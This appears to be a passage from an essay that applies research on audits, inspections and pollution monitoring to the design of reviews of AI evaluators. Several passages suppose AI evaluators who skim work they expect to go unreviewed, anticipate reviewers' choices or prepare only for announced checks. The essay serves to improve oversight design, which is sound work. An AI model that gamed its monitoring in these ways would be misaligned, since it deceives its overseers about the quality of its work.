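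Tanyi and Litt also looked at firms that moved from the three-yearly to the yearly schedule, and found that the firms' fees rose and their clients' accounts improved. Fixed differences between firms can't explain these changes, but growth could, because a firm moves to the yearly schedule by gaining clients.

After inspections started, the two groups also began to choose clients differently, with firms in the yearly group becoming more likely to drop risky clients and take on safe ones. This can improve the average quality of the accounts a firm audits even if the firm audits no more carefully. Tanyi and Litt still found a difference after matching clients with similar recorded characteristics, but an auditor may know things about a risky client that no database records. AI auditors could respond similarly if frequent reviews make difficult assessments risky for their reputations. The most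 careful organisations may then decline to assess the models that most need careful assessment.

Even if the schedule caused the improvement, firms may have been responding to feedback rather than fear. Tanyi and Litt point out that yearly inspections also give a firm more chances to learn what it is doing wrong. Frequent reviews might likewise help an AI evaluator because her reviewer shows her a kind of cheating she hadn't recognised.

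### When an audit becomes certain

An experiment on village roads in Indonesia comes much closer to isolating the effect of the threat of a check. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, officials learned before construction began that the agency would definitely audit their project and present the findings at a public village meeting.

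Olken measured theft by comparing what officials claimed to have spent on each road with what it had probably cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Some material is always lost during construction, so Olken's team also built four short test roads to measure the loss when nobody steals anything.

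About 28% of road spending was missing in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, compared with 19% in villages that expected one. The 8.5 percentage point difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference was 9.1 points (p = 0.034). One way of adjusting for location lowered the estimate for roads alone to 4.8 points but barely changed the estimate that included smaller works.

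The officials seem to have responded to the threat of an audit rather than to anything the auditors told them. Auditors visited some villages during construction but reached most only after the engineers had taken their measurements, and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing even when officials were certain of an audit. Since *p* was already 1 in the formula, *d* or *L* was probably too low. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural failures, such as missing receipts, that don't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose, and in their villages audits reduced missing spending to an estimated 6%. Olken couldn't assign election dates at random, but the pattern is consistent with a higher *L*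 making audits more effective.

Officials who expected an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't check. Olken suggests that this may have replaced some of the theft. Similarly, if an AI evaluator knows that reviewers re-read transcripts but never ask how she chose the tests, she may read the transcripts more carefully and spend less time devising tests that could reveal something new.

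Having more people watch was much less effective than having an auditor. In some villages, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing didn't fall measurably. Villagers reduced the amount missing from wages, which some of them were owed, but not from materials, where each could leave the checking to someone else. Publishing an evaluator's transcripts might have the same problem, because every reader can assume that someone else will examine them.

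Two things limit what the experiment implies for AI evaluators. It compared a 4% chance of an audit with certainty, so it doesn't show whether 20% would have been enough. It also concerned theft of gravel, which is deliberate. Olken checked whether the audits had instead led villages to use more competent builders. Better builders should also have improved inexpensive aspects of quality, such as how compact the road was, but these didn't improve. The result therefore applies to an evaluator who lacks a motive to read carefully, not to one whose attention lapses.

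### Extra visits that changed little

Smaller increases in frequency have produced weaker results. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to double how often inspectors visited a group of industrial plants. The researchers required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly better with pollution limits.

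Duflo and colleagues suggest that many of the extra visits went to plants where there was little to find. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

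That threefold advantage comes from a simulation, and it depends on the regulator having some idea of which plants are dirty. A reviewer of AI evaluators may have no such idea at first, because he has few past reviews to learn from. Targeting also has a drawback if people can guess where he will look. For example, Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that audit teams concentrate their effort on the audits that their firm ends up inspecting.

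Newbold, McKeary and colleagues, in *Restaurant Inspection Frequency and Food Safety Compliance*, tested frequency more directly in Hamilton, Ontario. Between 2001 and 2003, the share of scheduled visits to restaurants and similar premises that inspectors completed rose from 71% to 85%, and the share of visits that required no follow-up rose from 43% to 77%. The city noticed that this improvement then levelled off. By 2005 inspectors were completing 95% of scheduled visits, but the share that required no follow-up was still only 75%. To see whether even more visits would help, the researchers randomly assigned high-risk premises to three, four or five routine inspections in 2006.

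| Routine inspections in the year | Premises | Follow-up visits per inspection | Critical infractions per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 242 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 76 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 56 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Critical infractions are those most likely to make someone ill, such as storing food at the wrong temperature. They were slightly more common in kitchens that were inspected more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Before the study, 76% of the inspectors who answered a survey expected more routine inspections to reduce the need for follow-ups, and afterwards about 40% did.

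However, the groups in the table are no longer the ones the researchers drew at random. When inspectors missed planned visits to a restaurant, Newbold and colleagues moved it to a group with fewer inspections. If inspectors tended to postpone visits to clean kitchens, moving those restaurants would have made frequent inspection look less effective than it was. The groups with four and five inspections also ended up smaller than planned, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

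More importantly, nobody told the restaurant operators about the change, and most didn't notice it. People who don't know that their chance of review has risen have no reason to work differently. Olken's villagers improved after an announcement, most of them before any auditor came, while Hamilton's operators received extra visits without an announcement and didn't improve. More frequent reviews can therefore deter carelessness only if evaluators know about them.

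Even well-publicised reviews may add little if the people who still make mistakes have little to fear from them. One Hamilton inspector wrote that operators with repeated critical infractions "were not overly concerned about achieving greater compliance". For them, a fifth visit a year probably led to nothing worse than a short lecture. Others may not know how to do better, and several inspectors thought training food handlers would achieve more than visiting them. The same would apply to an AI evaluator who searches her transcripts for "sorry" and sincerely believes she has found every refusal.

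Reviewers' time is another constraint. A reviewer with 20 hours a month could spend four hours on each of five reports or one hour on each of 20. The second plan quadruples *p*, but it deters more carelessness only if a one-hour review is more than a quarter as likely to expose careless work as a four-hour review. If the reviewer needs two hours just to understand how the test worked, a one-hour review may expose almost nothing, and the second plan would deter less than the first.

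### After a pass or a failure

A review also changes how people work afterwards, and the direction of the change depends on the result. Aobdia, in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, studied this using confidential records from 2003 to 2013 of which audits the PCAOB had inspected and where it had found serious deficiencies. For the eight largest firms, he also had staff hours from 2008 to 2013.

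Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) reports that audit teams spent 9% more hours on a client in the year after a critical PCAOB finding, relative to audits that the PCAOB hadn't inspected. Partners, the most senior members of the team, spent 20% more. Two years after the finding, the client was less likely to have to correct its published accounts. Auditors also put more hours into uninspected audits if the same partner or office had received a critical finding on another audit.

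The extra partner hours suggest that inspectors were finding substantive problems, although some firms had complained that they found only paperwork errors and differences of opinion. A firm wouldn't need its most expensive staff to file documents properly. Improvements were largest when inspectors had also criticised the firm's general system of quality control. The firm had to fix that system within a year to keep the criticism out of the public report.

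After a clean inspection, the result in 72% of cases, audit quality fell the following year, and audit hours fell the year after that. Aobdia offers two explanations. A pass makes the PCAOB less likely to inspect the same audit the next year, so the auditors can ease off. They may also conclude that they have been doing more than the standard requires. Auditors who specialised in their client's industry didn't reduce their effort, perhaps because clients hire them to do more than the minimum.

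These explanations call for different remedies. If auditors relax because they expect to be left alone, the reviewer could keep the chance of another visit high after a pass, and Aobdia suggests adding some random inspections. Neither would help if passing has taught auditors that they could do less and still pass. In that case the reviewer might tell evaluators which parts of their work were excellent, or give grades above a bare pass, so that they have something to lose by doing only the minimum.

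Like much research on inspections, the study can't rule out that some of the changes it found would have happened anyway. Audits that receive a critical finding may have gone unusually badly that year, perhaps because a key person left, and would often have improved without an inspection. Similarly, a more ordinary audit is likely to follow an unusually good one. The extra hours on uninspected audits are harder to explain this way, because inspectors hadn't singled those audits out for their faults. Quality also fell a year before hours did, which is odd, perhaps because people who relaxed after a pass at first worked the same hours with less care.

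Aobdia thinks inspections do more good than harm, partly because few audits are inspected. At each of the largest firms, the PCAOB inspects about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year. If each audit had the same 5% chance of inspection and an inspection exposed careless work half the time, the penalty for exposure would have to be 40 times what carelessness saves to deter it. The PCAOB inspects riskier audits more often, so the true chance varies, but for most audits the penalty would still have to be large.

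Reviews have more effect on effort when their results are published. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the PCAOB is the only US regulator with inspection powers that must by law publish a report on every inspection of a public-company auditor. Aobdia found that clients of larger firms were more likely to leave after a critical finding. A reviewer who can only send AI evaluators a private note will probably have to check a much larger share of their work to have the same effect.

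### Fear of stricter reviews later

A critical finding can hurt an auditor immediately, through a public report or a lost client, and later, because inspectors will examine her work more closely next time. Liu and Matsuno call the effect of the immediate risk "static deterrence" and the effect of the later scrutiny "dynamic deterrence". Aobdia's figures can't distinguish between these effects, since auditors who work harder after a finding could be responding to either risk.

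The earlier formula can also include the fear of later scrutiny. Let *F* be the added burden of stricter reviews in future, such as the hours an evaluator would spend answering questions about work that turns out to be fine. She now loses *L* + *F* if she is exposed, so the threshold falls to *c* / (*d*(*L* + *F*)). If *F* is 200 hours and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold drops from 20% to about 13%. For an evaluator who plans to leave next month, *F* is zero and the threshold stays at 20%.

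In Liu and Matsuno's model, an auditor's record is clean if her last inspection found no deficiency and risky if it found one. They compare two policies in a two-period example that starts with a clean record. Under one policy, the regulator always has a 27% chance of detecting and reporting an existing deficiency. Under the other, the chance is 23% for auditors with a clean record and 90% for those with a risky one. The record-based policy uses about 3% less monitoring overall, yet auditors exert about 1% more effort and inspectors report about 4% fewer deficiencies.

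These gains are small, and they come from numbers that Liu and Matsuno chose for illustration. The paper, dated February 2026, is a proposal for a registered report, in which researchers set out their analysis plan before they have results. It contains no estimates yet of how much either kind of fear matters to real auditors.

Liu and Matsuno plan to estimate this by comparing the effort of auditors with clean and risky records. They can't observe effort, so they will classify it as high or low from hours worked, after adjusting for factors such as the number and size of a firm's clients. They start by assuming that this classification is right 70% of the time, but will also try other figures because that one can't be checked against the data. The estimates could be misleading if auditors often work long hours without much care.

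The model also assumes that auditors know how their record affects future monitoring and that the regulator sticks to its policy. A reviewer of AI evaluators could meet the first condition by announcing, for example, that he normally re-reads 2% of each batch but will re-read 20% of the next one if he finds a serious error. To meet the second, he would need enough time for the extra re-reading, which he might not have if several evaluators made serious errors in the same month.

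Lighter monitoring after a clean inspection can increase auditors' total effort if they work harder beforehand to keep their record clean. But effort may fall afterwards. Aobdia's auditors slackened after a pass, and in Liu and Matsuno's model, auditors in the final period work less hard with a clean record than with a risky one because they have less to fear from the current inspection. The proposed estimates are meant to establish, among other things, whether real auditors work harder to keep a clean record.

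## How effort shifts when reviews can be foreseen

The threshold calculation assumed that a reviewer is equally likely to pick any batch of work. An evaluator who can predict which batches are more likely to be reviewed can work carefully on those and skim the rest.

Suppose a reviewer will re-read five of an auditor's 100 batches this year, and she reads a batch carefully only if its chance of review is at least 4%. If the reviewer picks the five at random, every batch has a 5% chance, so she reads all 100 carefully. Now suppose she can identify 20 batches that will contain four of the five. Each of those has a 20% chance of review, and each of the other 80 has a 1.25% chance. She reads the 20 carefully and skims the other 80, although the reviewer still re-reads five. If her threshold were 10%, however, predictable reviews would lead to more careful reading. She would read 20 batches carefully,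 compared with none under random selection.

### How well auditors guess

Most audit partners at least try to predict which of their audits will be reviewed. The dissertation *Investigating the effects of post-audit review salience on auditor judgments* cites a 2009 survey by Stefaniak and Houston in which 63% of partners could anticipate, or tried to anticipate, which of their audits their own firm would pick for internal review. For PCAOB inspections, the figure was 62%. These percentages include partners who tried and failed, so they don't measure how often partners predict correctly.

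Large accounting firms run internal reviews alongside the PCAOB's inspections, and partners seem to predict the internal reviews well. Aobdia and Petacchi's *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* used proprietary PCAOB data to study these programmes at the US operations of the largest firms. It found that partners could predict both when the firm would inspect them and which of their audits it would choose. In response, the team and its lead partner concentrated their effort on that audit, and so did the quality review partner, whose job is to check the team's work.

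The PCAOB's inspections are harder to predict because it keeps its targets and selection method confidential, but the accounting professor Min Shen and three colleagues reconstructed much of the method. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) keeps logs of who opens companies' filings on its website. As George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025) explains, the researchers traced some of the visits between 2007 and 2016 to the PCAOB's internet addresses. They checked in two ways that these visits were related to inspections. First, for accounting firms on the three-yearly schedule, PCAOB searches rose by 61% to 132% in the years when inspectors were due. Second, the researchers had the names of 40 clients of the accounting firm KPMG that were on the PCAOB's list, because the names had come up in a criminal trial.

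The searches followed a pattern. Very large companies such as Apple came up almost every year. Companies also attracted searches when they left one of the four largest accounting firms for a smaller one or lost their chief financial officer, but a new chief executive made no apparent difference. The researchers then built a model to predict inspections of the four largest firms' audits from public data alone. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* reports that the model's predictions came close to the actual inspections. They can't match perfectly, because the PCAOB also picks an undisclosed number of audits at random.

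An accounting firm could build the same model and would find that the PCAOB relies heavily on public events, such as bankruptcies and corrections to published accounts, when choosing audits to inspect. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* criticises this because such events already signal a poor audit. It also found that the audits its model marked for inspection were no more likely than others to need corrections later. This is only weak evidence of poor targeting, because a good inspection might prevent a later correction.

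A reviewer of AI evaluators could easily fall into the same habits. He would probably read the report on each developer's flagship model, because people will ask him about it. He would also look closely at any evaluation that came before a public incident. An evaluator would know, without needing a statistical model, that her report on a minor update released in a quiet week would probably go unread.

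### Hours move to the work under review

In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*, Detzen, Gold and Wright (2024) asked 182 experienced auditors to plan the hours for an audit, and varied how likely inspectors were to look at a particular account. Auditors planned about seven more hours for trade receivables (money that customers owe the company) when the chance of inspection for that account was high than when it was low, even though its risk of error was the same. They took hours away from other accounts that inspectors were less likely to examine, including accounts with a high risk of error.

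Under auditing standards, auditors should test most thoroughly where serious errors are most likely, whether or not they expect an inspection. In the audit risk model, the chance of missing a serious error in an account is the chance that the account contains one multiplied by the chance that the auditor's tests fail to find it. Suppose an auditor will accept a 5% chance of missing a serious error. If an account has a 50% chance of containing one, her tests may overlook at most 10% of such errors (0.05 / 0.5). If it has a 10% chance, they may overlook half. She should therefore test the first account much more thoroughly. The model leaves out the chance of an inspection because a later inspection doesn't make an error more likely.

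The harm from moving hours depends on how much the risks differ. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's hacking tests contain a serious fault and a 30% chance that its manipulation tests do. Each hour of reading raises her chance of finding a fault, if there is one, by four percentage points. She expects her reviewer to care about hacking, so she moves seven hours there from manipulation. This raises her chance of catching a hacking fault by 2.8 percentage points (0.10 × 28) and lowers her chance of catching a manipulation fault by 8.4 points (0.30 × 28). Her reviewer sees more thorough work than he otherwise would have, but she is more likely to miss a serious fault in the same number of hours.

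The students in Bhaskar's study, described earlier, also put their extra effort into the client that inspectors favoured for inspection, though they took little from the other one. Students playing a game for an hour may not care about the conventions of auditing. Detzen and colleagues' participants had been trained in those conventions and used them at work, yet they still departed from them in the study. But they were only planning an audit, and a team carrying out a real one can still change its plan if it finds something odd in a neglected account.

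*Remembering fraud in the future* (2023) studied auditors as they carried out the tests they had planned. The results suggest that auditors are less likely to detect fraud in a high-risk area if they think inspectors are unlikely to look there. Encouraging auditors to decide in advance when and how they would act on signs of fraud made them more attentive in cases where their attention would otherwise have been low. An AI evaluator could, for example, plan to open the files the model read whenever a run succeeds in suspiciously few steps, whether or not she expects a review.

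An expected review doesn't always take hours from other work. In a dissertation experiment on review salience, 48 auditors each planned a single audit. Some were reminded of an upcoming PCAOB inspection, some of an internal review, and the rest of neither. The two groups reminded of a review budgeted more hours, planned more testing and would have charged higher fees. They also thought the client was riskier. Contrary to the hypothesis, they didn't reach more cautious judgments about what the client should report, but with only about 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The auditors also had only one client to plan for, so they could add hours without taking them from another. A working auditor would have to make time for the extra hours or bill someone for them.

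In remarks quoted by Bhaskar, Jeanette Franzel, a member of the PCAOB's board, said in 2013 that she would be concerned if partners set staffing and hours by guessing which audits would be inspected. It made her wonder about the audits they expected nobody to inspect. The lack of inspection makes those audits easy to neglect and also the hardest to study, since a researcher who relies on inspection reports sees only work that somebody chose to inspect.

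### Inspection years and monitored days

Auditors can also shift effort from one period to another. Accounting firms with few listed clients know that the PCAOB inspects them every three years. Its inspectors may examine an audit that the firm completed a few months earlier or one that is a year or two old. Abbott and Buslepp (2021), in *The impact of the PCAOB triennial inspection process*, compared audits from inspection years with audits from the years between.

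Abbott and Buslepp looked at the accruals in clients' accounts. An accrual records income or a cost before cash changes hands. Many accruals rest on estimates, which managers can adjust to make results look better, so researchers often treat low accruals as a sign of a strict auditor. Clients had significantly lower accruals in inspection years, which they attribute to extra work by the auditors. The audit firms apparently expected inspectors to concentrate on recent audits, since otherwise the firms would have had as much reason to be careful in the years between inspections.

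This may help explain the difference Tanyi and Litt found between firms inspected every year and those inspected every three years. If firms on the longer schedule relax in two years out of three, their average quality will be lower even if they are just as careful as the others when inspectors are due. Yearly inspections are equally predictable, but they leave no year in which to relax. Frequent inspections may therefore help partly by making it less useful to know the date.

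Abbott and Buslepp also found some evidence that firms learned this behaviour after the first round of inspections. In the first cycle of a new review system, AI auditors don't know how long the reviewer will stay away or which work the reviewer prefers to check, so they may be careful all the time. A pilot that ended after that cycle would then make the system look more effective than it would be by the third.

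Air pollution offers a clearer test, because researchers can measure it even when officials don't. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors sample the air once every six days. The sampling day rotates through the week, so the samples don't over-represent quiet days such as Sundays, but the dates are easy to predict. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data to compare the air in monitored areas on days with and without sampling.

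The air was significantly worse on days without sampling. Zou attributes the gap to short-term cuts in pollution on sampling days, especially when pollution was high and the city risked breaking the federal standard, so the readings were least reliable when accuracy mattered most. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on sampling days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. They have something to lose if their area breaks the standard, whereas a single factory might not care.

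Sampling pollution one day in six, on a schedule known in advance, can achieve little. Suppose pollution would normally be 10 units a day but falls to 8 on sampling days. The official record shows a 20% improvement, but residents still breathe 10 units on the other five days, so their average exposure is 9.67 units, an improvement of only about 3%.

Similarly, a manager at an AI developer might ask staff to follow the monitoring rules closely during the week of an assessor's visit. If they answered alerts within an hour that week but took up to three days otherwise, the assessor would report a one-hour response time even though nobody had lied to her. She could avoid this by asking for the timestamps of every alert and response since her last visit, as Zou used satellites that recorded pollution every day.

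Such records are only useful if the people under review can't switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 pollution monitors across the United States for signs that local officials had shut them down strategically. They found clusters of monitors with such signs in 14 metropolitan areas. One remedy they assess is filling the gaps with remote sensing. An AI assessor who relies on a developer's logs has the same problem, and should read the logs and also ask which runs have none.

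### Work already done

Polluters can adjust to a monitoring schedule because a monitor records pollution only on the days it runs. The PCAOB, by contrast, inspects finished audits. It routinely tells firms which audits it will inspect, but a firm that finds out after finishing an audit can no longer do that audit more carefully and can only change what the inspector sees, as KPMG did.

The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order in which the firm admitted the facts, describes how KPMG learned in advance which of its audits would be inspected. PCAOB inspectors had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they inspected in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG made improving its inspection results a priority. In 2015 it hired an official from the PCAOB's inspections group, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that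 year, the areas it would focus on and its selection criteria. KPMG had also hired a consultant to predict the following year's inspections, and its staff gave the consultant some of the confidential information.

The 2015 list helped KPMG less than one might expect, because the firm had already locked the working papers for all but two of the audits, and it doesn't appear that anyone changed them. In 2016, senior staff obtained the new list and oversaw a programme to review and revise certain working papers, although the firm had already issued its reports on those companies. KPMG's inspection results improved substantially. Senior staff obtained the list again in 2017, but colleagues found out and told the firm's leadership before anyone could change the relevant papers.

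The improvement in 2016 didn't help investors, because the audit reports they relied on were the same as before. Anyone measuring diligence by the share of audits with deficiencies would have concluded that KPMG's auditors were becoming more careful. The contrast with 2015 also suggests an easy safeguard. If evaluators have to lock their notes and verdicts before they learn which ones a reviewer wants, they can't improve them afterwards. They would still have a reason to guess the reviewer's choice in advance, but a leaked list would help them much less.

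Advance notice can also help people prepare what they will say. KPMG told some partners why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, so that they could tailor their replies to the inspectors' questions. The firm stressed giving the "best first answer" in its training materials, and its leaders believed that good replies significantly affected whether inspectors found a deficiency. A reviewer who mostly interviews evaluators is easier to prepare for than one who re-reads their transcripts, because an articulate evaluator can rehearse an explanation of work she did badly.

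If people know exactly what a test will contain, passing it may show nothing. The SEC's order also covers exams that KPMG gave its own staff on accounting principles and other topics. Auditors at all levels shared the answers. Some also altered instructions on the firm's server to lower the pass mark, and people passed with less than 25% of the questions right. A reviewer who plants known faults among an evaluator's transcripts would face a milder version of this problem if he reused the same faults, because colleagues would tell each other what to look for.

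### Whether the extra effort lasts

Announced reviews could still do good if preparing for them leads to lasting improvements. An evaluator who expects a review next month might fix a script that drops the last lines of long transcripts, and the fix would keep helping after the review. She might also read that month's transcripts twice, which wouldn't improve her work on the next month's.

The evidence from auditing suggests that most of the extra effort is of the second kind. Aobdia and Petacchi found that when a team received a good rating in an internal inspection, its effort immediately returned to its pre-inspection level. This was a sensible response, since the team had foreseen the inspection and its extra effort had made a good rating more likely.

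A bad rating had a longer effect, and teams put more work into that client for several years afterwards. A review finds fewer problems when teams prepare for it, so it also leads to less of this lasting effort. Suppose a team that has prepared has a 20% chance of a bad rating, and one caught by surprise has a 40% chance. Suppose also that preparation takes 50 hours and a bad rating leads to 150 extra hours over the next three years. The announced inspection then produces 80 extra hours on average (50 + 0.2 × 150), and the surprise one produces 60 (0.4 × 150). This comparison leaves out any work that teams do all year because a surprise is possible, and it counts every hour of preparation as useful.

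Many of the extra hours may not improve clients' accounts. In their working paper, Aobdia and Petacchi found that the added effort did so only where the firm's inspection programme was effective. Where it was not, the team was probably writing excessive documentation. The published version is more favourable to inspections. It reports some evidence of better accounts in the inspection year and takes this as a sign that inspections deter shirking. It limits the condition about effective programmes to the work that follows a bad rating. In both versions, a bad rating from an ineffective programme led to years of additional hours without better accounts.

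Whether advance notice of a review improves an AI evaluator's work depends on what she can do to pass it. Suppose she spends 50 hours preparing. If the reviewer only checks that every transcript has a comment beside it, she can spend those hours adding the missing comments, and she will have logged more work without reading more carefully. If he re-reads transcripts and compares his verdicts with hers, she has to spend the hours reading. The auditing studies suggest that notice isn't harmful in itself, provided the reviewer tests something that only careful work can produce.

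### What surprise would change

These studies show that people move their effort towards a review they can foresee, but not that total effort would be higher if nobody could foresee it. Abbott and Buslepp compared years within the same fixed cycle, and Zou compared days within one. The experiment by Detzen and colleagues compared a high chance of inspection with a low one. It had no group of auditors who were unable to tell which account inspectors would choose, so it doesn't show how such auditors would have divided their hours. The American Accounting Association's summary of the experiment nevertheless suggests that regulators consider more random inspections, so that auditors have less reason to guess.

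Effort spread evenly could also be too thin to be useful. Suppose an evaluator has 30 hours for three sets of tests and needs at least 15 to understand any one of them. If she divides her time equally because the reviewer might pick any set, she will understand none of them. If she knew the reviewer would pick the set with the highest risk of a serious fault, she would understand at least that one. The auditors in Detzen and colleagues' study did harm because the accounts that interested inspectors were not the ones most at risk of error. If a reviewer picks the work where faults are most likely and most serious, an evaluator who anticipates his choice will spend her time roughly where it is most needed.

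Random selection should make it harder for auditors to protect themselves by concentrating on a few audits, but Bhaskar raises another doubt about it. She attributes part of the harm in her experiment to anxiety, and auditors who see a high risk of inspection but can't manage it may become more anxious. Her experiment didn't test this, and one could equally argue that auditors who can't guess which audit will be inspected will stop worrying about it.

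How harmful predictability looks also depends on what a study measures. The strongest evidence that effort shifts comes from researchers who could observe the unreviewed work, such as Zou, who used satellites, and Abbott and Buslepp, who used accounts from the years between inspections. If they had seen only the monitored days or the inspection years, they would have found clean air and strict audits. Counting faults can also make predictability look worse than it is. A surprise visit usually finds people working at their ordinary standard, so it may turn up more faults than an announced one even if both have the same effect on work during the rest of the year. If a developer switched from announced to surprise reviews and the number of faults doubled, that would mostly show that people used to tidy up beforehand.

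To find out whether unannounced reviews make evaluators more careful, one would have to measure work that was not reviewed. For example, an AI institute could tell only half of its evaluators the date and target of each review. It could then plant known faults in batches that no reviewer would check, and count how many each group found.

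## When to announce a review and when to draw it at random

Until someone runs such an experiment, economic theory is the best guide to using a fixed number of reviews. A reviewer could pick work at random and keep his choice secret, or he could announce beforehand where he will look. As the earlier example with 100 batches showed, a few random reviews spread over everyone's work may deter nobody, even though secrecy keeps evaluators from preparing for them.

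*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school exams to the policing of speeding drivers. If a few police cars patrol a long road in secret, each driver runs so little risk of being caught that everyone speeds. If the police announce which stretch they will watch, drivers at least slow down there.

Suppose evaluators will produce 100 files this year, each recording one assessment. They work carefully on a file if its chance of review is at least 0.2, the threshold from the earlier example. With 25 reviews, a random draw gives every file a chance of 0.25, so all 100 get careful work. With 12 reviews, the chance falls to 0.12 and the evaluators skim every file. The reviewer can still get careful work on half of the files by announcing that all 12 reviews will fall within a named group of 50, which gives each file in that group a chance of 0.24.

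| What the reviewer announces | Careful files with 25 reviews | Careful files with 12 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw from all 100 files | 100 | 0 |
| The exact files he will review | 25 | 12 |
| A random draw from a named group of 50 | 50 | 50 |

At a threshold of 0.2, one review can protect up to five files (1 / 0.2), provided nobody knows which of the five the reviewer will open. Twelve reviews could therefore cover a group of 60, but this would leave no margin for evaluators who underestimate their chances of being reviewed.

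With 12 reviews, the reviewer should announce the group but keep secret which files in it he will review. If he kept the group secret as well, evaluators would assume a chance of 0.12 and skim, much as Hamilton's restaurants didn't respond to extra inspections that nobody had told them about. The announcement also tells the evaluators who wrote the other 50 files that nobody will check them. This does no harm in the example, because they would have skimmed anyway, but real evaluators who work carefully out of pride might take it as permission to stop being careful. The reviewer should at least fill the group with the files in which a missed fault would do the most damage.

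The reviewer could also draw a new group to review every quarter and announce it at the start. Evaluators would still skim about half of the files, but no team could count on being exempt all year. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) supports a similar approach in policing. It shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with random crackdowns, meaning intermittent periods of unusually intense surveillance.

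Whether to concentrate reviews also depends on how much a reviewer learns from each extra hour. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) reports a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for one inspector and two people. Suppose the inspector has ten hours and needs most of the first five to understand a test. Five hours might then expose careless work 10% of the time, and ten hours 60% of the time. If he splits his hours equally, each person faces a 10% chance of exposure. If he tosses a coin and spends all ten hours on one of them, each faces a 30% chance. But if five hours exposed careless work 40% of the time and ten hours only 50%, each person would face a 40% chance with splitting and 25% with the coin toss. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) also finds that treating people equally isn't always best, even when they are identical.

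### When people have different thresholds

Suppose 40 files come from evaluators with a threshold of 0.05, perhaps because a bad review would end their careers. Another 40 come from evaluators with a threshold of 0.2, and the last 20 come from overworked evaluators with a threshold of 0.5. A draw of 12 from all 100 files protects only the first 40.

A reviewer who knew the thresholds could announce a separate draw for each group. He would need two reviews for the first group (40 × 0.05) and eight for the second (40 × 0.2). His other two reviews would ensure careful work on four files in the third group, for a total of 84 files done carefully. Ensuring careful work on all 100 files would take 20 reviews with separate draws, compared with 50 for a single draw over everything.

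Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated on people who find the desired behaviour difficult. He recommends telling students who find learning hard what the exam will cover. A student who can't face the whole syllabus may still learn three announced chapters. Students who find learning easy would study everything if anything might come up, so they learn less when they know the questions. An understaffed evaluation team resembles the first kind of student, and it may work more carefully if it knows which tests the reviewer will check than if those tests are drawn in secret.

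In practice the reviewer can only guess the thresholds. Suppose he has 25 reviews and everyone has the same threshold, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Drawing from all 100 files gives each a 0.25 chance of review, which protects all of them if the threshold is 0.1 and none if it is 0.3, for an average of 50. Drawing from a named group of 80 raises the chance to 0.31, which protects those 80 files at either threshold but leaves the other 20 unprotected.

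### Reviews that also inform

So far we have treated reviews only as a way to deter carelessness. A reviewer may also want to learn how good an evaluator is, for instance to decide whether to trust her with the riskiest models. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) shows when to inspect if inspections serve both purposes.

In the model, a firm sells a product of either high or low quality. Quality changes at random, but effort makes it more likely to become high and stay high. Customers can't see quality, so the firm earns money in proportion to its reputation, which is how likely customers think high quality is. An inspection costs the regulator money and makes the current quality public. The regulator commits to a schedule in advance and wants the firm to make full effort all the time.

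The firm benefits from effort only if an inspection comes before the resulting quality has faded. Let *T* be the time until the next inspection, *r* the rate at which the firm discounts future income, *λ* the speed at which quality changes and *k* the cost of effort. The firm makes full effort if, at every moment, the next inspection seems close enough that the expected value of e^(−(*r* + *λ*)*T*) is at least *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*.

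Random inspections can meet this condition with far fewer visits. In one illustration, Varas and colleagues set *r* to 0.1, *λ* to 1 and *k* to 0.2. If we count time in years, their formulas imply that inspections on fixed dates must be no more than about 1.4 years apart. Random inspections need to come only once every 3.2 years on average if their rate is constant, meaning that the chance of a visit next month doesn't depend on when the last one was. Under fixed dates, the firm is most tempted to relax just after an inspection, so the gap has to be short enough to motivate it then. That gives the firm more incentive than it needs as the next date approaches. A constant rate requires fewer inspections because it avoids this excess and gives the firm just enough incentive at every moment.

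A random inspection may come a week after the last one, when the regulator already knows the firm's quality. The longer he waits, the less sure he is of that quality and the more he learns by inspecting. If information is his main concern, he should therefore inspect on fixed dates.

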